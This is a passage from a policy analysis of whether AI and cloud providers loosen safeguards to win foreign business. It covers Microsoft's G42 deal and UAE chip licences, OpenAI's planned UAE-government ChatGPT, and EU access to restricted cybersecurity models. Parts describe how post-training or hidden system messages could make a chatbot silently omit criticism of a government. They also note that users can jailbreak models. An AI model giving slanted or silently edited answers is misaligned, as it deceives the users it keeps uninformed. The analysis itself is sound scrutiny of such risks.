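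Enforcement still had some effect. Microsoft stopped supplying a project that broke its rules, forced a costly move, and publicly confirmed part of The Guardian's reporting. It also showed other governments that a large American provider will sometimes enforce its terms. This may deter violations by customers that cannot easily switch providers, and few customers have an army's resources or three other American suppliers to choose from.

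Israeli officials wrote the ban on suspension into the Nimbus contract four years before any company suspended service to them, and the events of 2025 showed that their fear was reasonable. Berger expects that if such cutoffs become common, security agencies will avoid depending on private companies, especially foreign ones. They could also copy Israel and demand contracts that forbid a cutoff. A government with enough money and several bidders can probably get such a contract, unless the providers' home states prohibit suppliers from giving up the power to suspend service. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should take part in these decisions, but warns that hasty rules could do harm. Federal involvement could also weaken enforcement, since a government that regards the customer as an ally might tell the company to keep the service running.

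## Microsoft and G42: a deal that added safeguards

Microsoft enforced its ordinary terms in Israel, but in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) it negotiated stricter ones with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. It has since credited its security work with getting American chips into the UAE early. If dependable safeguards help a provider win foreign business, the effect should be easy to see in this case.

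### What $1.5 billion bought

G42 builds data centres, develops AI models in Arabic and sells cloud services. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Brad Smith joined G42's board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). In return, Microsoft received a minority stake and a large customer, since G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure. The companies also planned to sell AI services together across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

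The stake is a small part of Microsoft's spending in the UAE. In November 2025 the company put the total at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, about two-thirds of it on data centres.

American officials distrusted G42 because of its links to China. According to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and a House committee found that it had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 began to cut these links before Microsoft invested. Its representatives told visiting American scholars that it had sold its shares in ByteDance and other Chinese companies in November 2023, and that it had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one conceded that much of the hardware had already lost value. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*,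 a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by four of the visitors, expresses doubt that the sale was a real break, because another Abu Dhabi fund, also overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, had reportedly taken over the holdings.

### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

Despite its name, the agreement that came with the investment is a contract between two companies. The American and Emirati governments advised on it but are not parties to it. Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties, and says it changed the draft in response. Microsoft and G42 each promise to meet or exceed American standards in four areas:

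- *Cybersecurity and physical security.* In 2024 Smith described one option as a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted access for the chips and for model weights, the trained parameters of a model. He presented it as a possibility, not a settled plan.
- *Export controls and technology transfer.* G42 must comply with American rules as they change.
- *Data protection and responsible AI.* G42 is adopting Microsoft's own policies on how to design and use AI applications. These include "red teaming", in which staff attack a system to find its flaws.
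- *Customer vetting.* G42 must establish who is using Microsoft's technology, and may not let Chinese firms train AI models on it.

The vetting rule went further than US law. Regulators had proposed a similar rule but had not enacted it, according to a Reuters interview with Smith that Free Malaysia Today published as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. To enforce the contract, according to the same interview, Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42, take a dispute to arbitration in London rather than to Emirati courts, and seize assets in many countries if G42 is found in breach.

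A joint committee of the two companies handles day-to-day supervision and meets every quarter. The companies' joint statement, *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (Microsoft, 2024), adds that both governments provide "support and oversight", but doesn't explain how. This leaves Microsoft as G42's supplier, part-owner and main enforcer, so it would put its own investment at risk by reporting a serious breach.

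Neither company has released the text of the agreement. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing. Outsiders know about the agreement only from company statements, interviews and press reports. From these, Chavez (2025) concluded in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that it appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. G42's projects with other suppliers seem to fall outside it. That gap could become very large, because G42 told the CSIS group that it wanted 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provides for.

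### The chip licences

Microsoft also needed permission from the US Commerce Department to bring advanced chips into the country. The department approved a licence in September 2024, and Axios learned the main conditions from people familiar with it. Microsoft must bar from the facility anyone from a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and anyone on the department's list of restricted foreign parties. The ban also covers staff of any organisation headquartered in China. Nobody from an embargoed country may use the chips to train models.

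By Microsoft's count, the licences it obtained under the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. Further licences, approved in September 2025 under the Trump administration, allow the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That brings the total to 81,900, almost four times the earlier figure. Microsoft described the conditions on the 2025 licences as "updated and stringent" but did not publish them.

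Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get licences under Biden "in no small measure" because of its work to meet the conditions. It was also the first to get them under Trump. Microsoft's explanation is plausible but hard to check. Every licence holder has to meet the conditions of its licence, so compliance explains why Microsoft qualified but not why other companies were still waiting. They may have applied later or lobbied less.

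Smith said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that Microsoft had been about to run out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said.

### Rivals catch up

Microsoft's lead under the Trump administration was short. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Washington had cleared exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return. A month later, Smith still described other large cloud companies' access as something to come, so it is unclear how quickly the chips followed. G42 itself received clearance in November for 35,000 GB300-class systems. Each GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, so this allowance was larger than the one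 Microsoft had received two months earlier.

Some of these projects had lighter private terms. Chavez found no equivalent of Microsoft's agreement at Stargate UAE, the campus G42 is building with OpenAI and others, although a general framework between the two governments applied to it. Amazon's joint project in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company, had no published security agreement. But Chavez expected the export licences for Gulf projects to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require usage logs and American inspections. Microsoft's rivals may therefore face many of the same safeguards even without a contract like its own.

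In July 2026 the Commerce Department largely removed the licence requirement. Its rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets eight American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. Emirati government agencies can do the same, as can G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, but the exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or won a new approval by then. Other Emirati companies still need licences or individual approval. The rule does not require Amazon or Google to sign anything like Microsoft's agreement with G42.

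Microsoft's safeguards therefore gave it a head start of at most 22 months, counted from its September 2024 licence. Its competitors now have the same access without negotiating such a contract. They may also have benefited from Microsoft's effort, if the deal helped to persuade the US government that the UAE could protect American technology. This may make other providers less willing to volunteer for an expensive agreement.

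The deal was probably a minor reason for the change, though. The rule describes the UAE's export controls as effective, but it gives more space to the country's military help against Iran and its investment in the United States. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Democrats in Congress have raised the possibility that an investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency venture influenced the chip approvals. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of the venture, World Liberty Financial, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion of influence, and no inquiry has found improper conduct.

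While American companies were gaining easier terms, G42 kept offering more concessions. By February 2026 it had agreed to build what Helberg called a "common operating picture", a system that lets American officials check who is using its chips. In September, The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American owners to keep its access to chips after April 2027.

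### Did G42 want the safeguards?

G42 seems to have accepted the safeguards mostly as a condition of getting American chips. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told Reuters that the company had made a commercial decision to work with American partners and would have to meet the requirements of those partners and the US government. Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they were willing to drop Chinese AI suppliers mainly because they believed American technology was ahead.

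Another G42 executive complained to the same group that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance", and that the company was losing customers to competitors without such strict controls. This is some of the most direct evidence in these cases that safeguards can lose a seller business. The executive wanted the United States to standardise the requirements and apply them to companies around the world, and did not ask to drop them.

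Some evidence points the other way, but it comes from messages that G42 and the UAE aimed at Washington. G42 told the CSIS group that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government standard. It also advertised its security to Semafor as "gold-standard" while it was waiting for chip licences. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the agreement with Microsoft as a sign that the country is reliable. A US–UAE working group, in a statement posted by UAE Preferred, tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance".

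Emirati customers value safeguards that protect the buyer. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a sovereign cloud to run government services. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, chose a similar arrangement so that its data would stay under Emirati rules. Semafor traces G42's interest in secure systems partly to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that lets US investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad. Some of the security that G42 now advertises to the US government was first meant to protect data from such demands.

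The deal clearly passes two of the four tests, since it created new safeguards and came with a foreign sale. Microsoft also had a rival in Huawei. A Microsoft representative told the CSIS group that Huawei was exploiting America's slow chip approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials. But China could not supply comparable chips in large numbers, so the UAE had little power to get the conditions dropped.

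The deal fails the test of other causes, because the US government wanted most of these safeguards and controlled the supply of chips. The safeguards made Microsoft more attractive to the Commerce Department, but there is little sign that they made it more attractive to G42. Competition with China created pressure for looser controls. Smith warned the Trump administration in 2025 that overly strict export controls could push allies towards Chinese technology, according to a Financial Times report cited by Semafor. Microsoft was asking the US government to relax the limits on chip sales while promoting its own record of meeting them.

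### Limits on the Emirati state

Almost all the published safeguards are meant to keep American technology away from China. They restrict who may enter a building, own a supplier or train a model. They do little to protect Emirati dissidents from the Emirati police.

According to a 2024 Semafor report cited in the CSIS paper, the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries. If the report is accurate, the surveillance ban is broader than the one in Microsoft's general terms, which covers mass surveillance of civilians. It is also the opposite of what Google and Amazon reportedly accepted in Israel. But without the contract's text, outsiders can't tell how it defines surveillance, whether it binds an Emirati ministry that buys through G42, or whether "other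 governments" includes the UAE's own.

These details matter because of the country's record of surveillance. The CSIS paper cites a *Wired* investigation into years of hacking and mass surveillance of journalists, human rights activists and opponents of the state by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. G42 promised not to use Microsoft's technology for surveillance, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the country's national security adviser.

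The known forms of monitoring would probably miss a violation. As in Israel, Microsoft does not look at what its customers store. G42's systems monitor for sudden changes in computing use, which could mean that a customer is training a dangerously large model, but searching a population's messages might not cause such a change. The common operating picture is designed to show whether unauthorised people are using the chips, and an Emirati security agency would be authorised. Chavez found that no American body was responsible for monitoring how customers abroad use exported AI, and warned that American companies might compromise on human rights to protect their access to Gulf markets and money.

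The July 2026 rule weakens the reported ban further. It now allows agencies including the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces to receive advanced chips without a licence. An agency that runs open-weight models on its own chips needs neither Azure nor G42, and Microsoft's terms would not apply to it.

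## OpenAI's national versions of ChatGPT and the United Arab Emirates

Microsoft's contract with G42 mostly controls who may use American technology. OpenAI's work with G42 raises a question about another safeguard, the rules on what a model tells people or leaves out. In February 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, and that the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. Such a model would refuse more questions than the ordinary ChatGPT, but building it might mean OpenAI had given up a limit on how a state uses its product.

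### What OpenAI offers governments

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries, to give their citizens a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and to contribute to national start-up funds. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which began in the United States. OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", and listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among its principles. The programme also had a commercial purpose, and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described global expansion as one key to making the company's huge investments pay off.

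The UAE was the first partner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the partners would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, while the UAE would invest in the American data centres and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI has since added education, health, skills training, cybersecurity and disaster relief to the programme under George Osborne, a former British finance minister.

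### How OpenAI adapts a model to a country

Training a leading model from scratch for each country would cost too much. OpenAI instead adapts an existing model through post-training, a stage commercial chatbots normally go through anyway, according to the Semafor report *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). Developers show the model examples of good answers, or score its answers, and adjust its parameters to make answers like the examples or the high-scoring ones more likely. A fairly small number of examples can improve a model's Emirati Arabic because its original training text already contains some of the dialect. Training it on examples of refusals to discuss the ruling family would likewise teach it to refuse such questions.

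OpenAI can also place instructions that the user does not see, called system messages, ahead of a conversation, and business customers can add their own. A separate filter can block certain questions or answers. Post-training is harder to trace than an instruction because there is no written text to extract or leak. None of these methods gives a government complete control. Albergotti notes that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can "jailbreak" them, or trick them into ignoring their restrictions.

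### What OpenAI confirmed about the UAE version

OpenAI officials told Semafor that a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT was in development for use by the UAE government. Some of Semafor's unnamed sources said this version would accommodate the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

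That last statement is evidence of what the customer wanted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The details were still unsettled in February, and Albergotti wrote only that the version "may come with content restrictions". The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* repeated the account and dated the companies' partnership to October 2023.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that OpenAI has delivered this version, so nobody outside the project can say what it does. The nearest thing to it is a set of four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carried the state news agency's description of them:

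- *Permits and certificates.* The Abu Dhabi government is translating some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. A pilot on food imports is already running.
- *Oil and gas.* ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
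- *Investment.* Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, will use them to find investments and assess risks.
- *Wider adoption.* Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to government, businesses and education.

According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), an Abu Dhabi official said that the partnership began early in 2026. Semafor published its story at about that time, so the permit system could be part of the project that OpenAI officials had confirmed. But Semafor described a chatbot, and the state agency's text does not mention one made for the UAE.

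A model that checks food shipments against import regulations has little opportunity to give politically slanted answers. The five-year agreement creates more opportunity because it covers schools, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), and pupils will presumably ask about history and government. Neither account mentions any restriction on what the models may tell pupils.

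### The localization statement, clause by clause

OpenAI published its own account of national versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as the Semafor report. The account draws on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In the account, OpenAI makes some promises for every use of its models, including OpenAI for Countries, and others only for products that it provides directly to consumers.

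| Promise | Where it applies | What it leaves open for a government version |
|---|---|---|
| Models will not enable severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance | Everywhere | How OpenAI would detect them |
| Nobody may use models for exclusion, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes" | Everywhere | Whether a chatbot that favours the government counts as manipulation |
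| OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI | Everywhere | Whether a ministry may read what its staff or citizens ask |
| People will have easy access to reliable safety-critical information | Consumer products | The whole promise |
| Localization may change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented" | Consumer products | The whole promise |
| Each answer will disclose what type of content OpenAI left out for legal reasons, and why, and will also mark any information it added | Consumer products | The whole promise |

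The bans on persecution and mass surveillance would cover a security agency that used a model to identify the government's critics, but they would not clearly cover a chatbot that left those critics out of its answers. The ban on manipulation comes closer to covering such a chatbot, but OpenAI does not define "manipulation" in the statement. The ban could apply to any official chatbot that hides criticism of the state from citizens, or only to covert campaigns. If it applies only to covert campaigns, the UAE could argue that any government website presents its own policies favourably.

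The promise of factual balance is much more precise, but it probably does not cover a government version. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) encouraged but did not require businesses that build on its models, and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts, to follow the consumer principles. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a newer version in December, and the February statement kept the same division between consumers and these customers. A ministry that gave its staff ChatGPT, or built a public chatbot on OpenAI's models, would presumably count as one of these customers.

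OpenAI's promises cover what it provides "directly to consumers", so it is less clear whether they would apply if OpenAI built and hosted a national version that the government then offered to citizens. OpenAI could argue that the government was the provider, although citizens might see ChatGPT's name on the product and assume that the usual rules applied.

Local law also limits OpenAI's promises to consumers. The October Spec said that localization may not override OpenAI's binding principles, except to comply with the law. The February statement leaves the exception out of that promise, but its disclosure clause covers content that OpenAI omits because of "legal requirements", so the exception evidently survives. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, restates OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products,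 such as ChatGPT. Taken literally, that promise covers hidden instructions but not post-training, the method OpenAI reportedly uses to make a national version. The February promise protects consumers better because it covers localization by any method.

### One question in three products

Semafor illustrates the plan for consumers with the example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. The table applies OpenAI's published rules to a case in which a resident of such a country asks which states recognise same-sex marriage and what its supporters argue.

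| Product | Likely answer | What the user learns about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Global ChatGPT, where no such law applies | It lists the states and sets out the main arguments | There are none |
| Localized consumer ChatGPT | It gives whatever the law allows, perhaps the list without the arguments | A notice says what kind of content is missing and that the law is the reason |
| Government version | It could match the consumer version, refuse without explanation or give the official view as if it were undisputed | Possibly nothing |

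The notice matters because a reader who knows that something was removed to comply with the law can look for it elsewhere, whereas a user of the government version might think the answer was complete.

Someone must also decide what the law covers. A list of countries is not obviously "promotion", but a provider might remove it anyway for fear of the regulator. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain who makes such decisions or whether the company will publish them. If the user asked instead where to get a confidential HIV test, the promise about safety-critical information should protect the answer in the consumer product, but that promise would be only a recommendation for the government version.

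### Who would check

OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Model Spec and reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 80% to 89% for the five later models it listed. Those rates are for its general models. A national version could do well on the same tests and still avoid a few subjects that matter to one government, because the tests cover the whole Spec with a small number of scenarios.

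Outsiders can check the consumer product by asking it the same questions in Dubai and in London, but they can't do this with a model that only ministries can use. OpenAI, G42 and the government could inspect it, but all three would have reasons to keep quiet about a problem. OpenAI did not mention an outside auditor in its February statement.

The permit system in Abu Dhabi runs through OpenAI's own service, on chips in the UAE, so OpenAI may be able to monitor or suspend it. The published accounts of the November agreements do not describe any monitoring or grounds for suspension.

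### Whether extra refusals make a safeguard weaker

The safeguard at risk is OpenAI's rule against slanted or silently edited answers. Counting refusals would make a censored model look safer than an uncensored one, even though some refusals cause harm. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent restrains a user who might hurt others. But if a model refuses to discuss a ruler's critics because the ruler's government asked for that, the refusal serves the government as a customer and harms the people it keeps uninformed.

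The Model Spec supports this view. In it, OpenAI writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "is itself a form of agenda" and gives the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example. An acceptable answer describes the killings and the censorship that followed, and an evasive one breaks the rule. But the rule is only a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's levels, and customers can override it implicitly.

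Added political refusals should therefore count as loosening when the provider drops or narrows a rule that had limited the state's control of information. A public chatbot would meet that standard if it silently omitted criticism of the government or presented the official line as neutral fact. An assistant that helped civil servants draft letters in line with government policy would not, because they would know whose views they were writing down. The localized consumer product is harder to classify. Its users lose information, but the cause is a law that applies to every seller, and OpenAI promises to tell them about the omissions.

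A defender of OpenAI could reply that the company already allows this kind of slant. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without telling the user about the instruction. If any business can give its chatbot a political slant, the UAE would not need an exception to get one, and OpenAI would not have changed a safeguard to make the sale.

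This is a good objection, and on present evidence the UAE case does not pass the first of the four tests. But OpenAI's reason for giving businesses so much freedom does not apply to governments. In the Spec, OpenAI relies on competition to penalize businesses that restrict their users too much. A customer who dislikes a shop's biased chatbot can go to another shop, but residents have only one government, which can also block other sources of information. Applying a rule written for businesses to a state would therefore weaken users' protection even if the rule's wording stayed the same.

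### Capital and market share

The UAE had its own alternative to ChatGPT. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the country unveiled Jais 3, an Arabic model that Abu Dhabi's AI university built with Inception42. OpenAI's main partner in the country is therefore also developing a competing model, which it could train to follow any political line. But Albergotti writes that only the United States and China can build models like those behind ChatGPT, so Jais gives the UAE more leverage in negotiating over an official chatbot than over models for demanding work.

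OpenAI also wants Emirati investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. This was a secondary sale, so the money went to existing shareholders rather than to OpenAI. By February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion, and Albergotti thought Abu Dhabi might prove crucial. When OpenAI signed the November agreements, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

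A rough calculation suggests how the two motives compare. If all of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents paid OpenAI $20 a month, the company would earn about $2.6 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the money under discussion in November. Real consumer revenue would be far lower, though contracts with the government and large companies would bring in more. But the UAE is also a base for selling to other countries. OpenAI says the Abu Dhabi cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population.

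OpenAI probably has a stronger reason to please the Emirati government as an investor than as a customer, but the two are hard to separate because OpenAI for Countries was designed to combine them. The same circle of people is also involved in both, since Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, which is OpenAI's partner and a backer of MGX. If OpenAI did make a political concession to the UAE, it would be weak evidence about the effect of competition for customers, much weaker than a similar concession to a country with no money to invest.

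### Estonia, Chile and Malta

No public report describes other governments in the programme making political demands, but most of them have not asked for a specially trained model. In November 2026 Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI on administrative paperwork, training for civil servants and support for start-ups. The memorandum is non-binding and commits Chile to no purchases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Malta's agreement combines a locally designed course with access to ChatGPT Plus, the ordinary paid version, according to OpenAI. Neither deal gives the government an obvious way to change the model's answers about politics.

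Estonia is a better comparison because OpenAI is testing a localized ChatGPT for students there, which incorporates the national curriculum and local teaching methods. A curriculum involves choices about history and politics, so Estonia could have asked for a particular line on either, but there is no sign that it did. This suggests that pressure for political content comes from particular governments rather than from localization itself, though one small pilot can't establish that.

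The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product that schools and universities administer for their students. OpenAI's consumer promises therefore may not apply to it, just as they may not apply to a version for an Emirati ministry. Estonian students have other protection, since teachers, parents and a free press can see the answers and complain about them.

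## Access to restricted cybersecurity models in Europe in 2026

In May 2026, through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI offered the European Union a cybersecurity model that refuses fewer requests than its ordinary models. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos, a model with similar skills, from every EU body. About three weeks later, Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. If competition for foreign users loosens safeguards, we would expect this sequence, in which one provider relaxes its limits and a stricter rival follows. But both companies had other reasons to act, and the strongest foreign-market pressure on Anthropic that summer led it to add a safeguard.

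### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of these flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

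Such a model can help a software company find and repair a flaw, or help a criminal find it first and use it to steal data or shut down a hospital. Their requests can look identical, so a filter has trouble telling them apart. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to block the dangerous uses, so it limited access to vetted customers. It relied on this vetting to prevent much of the misuse that an ordinary chatbot is meant to prevent by refusing requests. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use because it wanted them to repair as much as possible before equally capable models spread to less careful developers.

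Most of the first users of Mythos were American. European banks and governments ran software in which it had found flaws, but no EU institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

Anthropic tried in April to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, but the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government, as Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

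### How OpenAI's access levels work

OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone but varied how much the model would refuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | Who gets it | How the model behaves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | Standard filters block many security requests |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Defenders whom OpenAI has checked and approved | Fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs |
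| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group that passes stricter checks | Fewest refusals, for specialised work such as authorised tests of an organisation's own defences |

At the second level, the filters still block requests to steal passwords, spread malware or break into other people's systems. OpenAI began a limited preview of the third level on 7 May for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It described GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

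OpenAI combined the lower refusal rates with other safeguards. It verifies applicants' identities, limits the most permissive version to approved uses and monitors for misuse. From 1 June, it also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who took over such an account would get the same permissions. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had equivalent protection.

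OpenAI therefore partly replaced one safeguard, the model's refusals, with more customer vetting and monitoring. This works only if the checks are good, because an impostor who passed them would have a more compliant model than the public does. Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the checks are.

### Two offers to Brussels

OpenAI made its offer to the EU on 11 May, four days after the preview began. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries, wrote to the European Commission, and the company started contacting member states, as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The offer, called the OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan, covered businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU institutions, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site.

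TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reports that some large European companies, including Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA, already had access to GPT-5.5. It also cites tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. The EU therefore had a realistic alternative to Anthropic.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier quickly contrasted the two companies, praising OpenAI for coming forward and saying that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to talks about access (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*). The week before, Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice".

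Anthropic changed its position over the weekend of 30–31 May, when it told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides had not yet settled the terms. A source told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that they still needed a framework to keep access secure on the European side.

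On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. NATO and ENISA were among them, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### Did OpenAI's offer move Anthropic?

Anthropic's decision came three weeks after OpenAI's offer, soon enough for the offer to have influenced it. The offer gave the Commission a willing supplier to praise in public, which made Anthropic's position more awkward. It also meant European companies might build their security work around a competitor's model. But no public document or statement from the talks ties Anthropic's decision to OpenAI, and several other pressures could also explain the timing.

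The Commission had been lobbying Anthropic since soon after the April announcement, and its officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press their case. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access, and the European Central Bank called banks together to discuss the risk. The Next Web attributes the change to this combined pressure, and Euronews (2026) to "intense lobbying by Brussels".

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's turnover, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Regnier had used the prospect of these powers as leverage in May, saying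 that once they took effect the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos.

The threat had limits. The Next Web wrote that the AI Act could not compel an American company to share its most powerful model, while Pisonero Hernández wrote that the Commission would be able to demand access. Both may be right, because a regulator's right to evaluate a model does not give a cybersecurity agency the right to use it to protect networks. The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both have reason to help an authority that will soon supervise them, and OpenAI may have made its offer partly for that reason.

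Anthropic also had less reason to keep an EU agency out because it was days away from releasing a public version of the technology. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests and passes them to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

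The best evidence against a large role for OpenAI is that Anthropic had tried to expand the programme in April, before OpenAI made its offer. The White House objected, and Anthropic said the June expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry and the US government. If Washington's objections were the main obstacle, Anthropic could have expanded once they eased, even without OpenAI's offer. However, it is not publicly known whether the April list included any EU body.

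OpenAI's offer probably strengthened the Commission's bargaining position and may have sped up Anthropic's decision, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Any sale was small, and in June it was still unclear whether ENISA would pay. Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. The companies stood to gain goodwill with a regulator and with the large European businesses it oversees. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* described model access as a prize that governments and companies were racing to secure.

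### Competitive loosening, or a way to arm defenders

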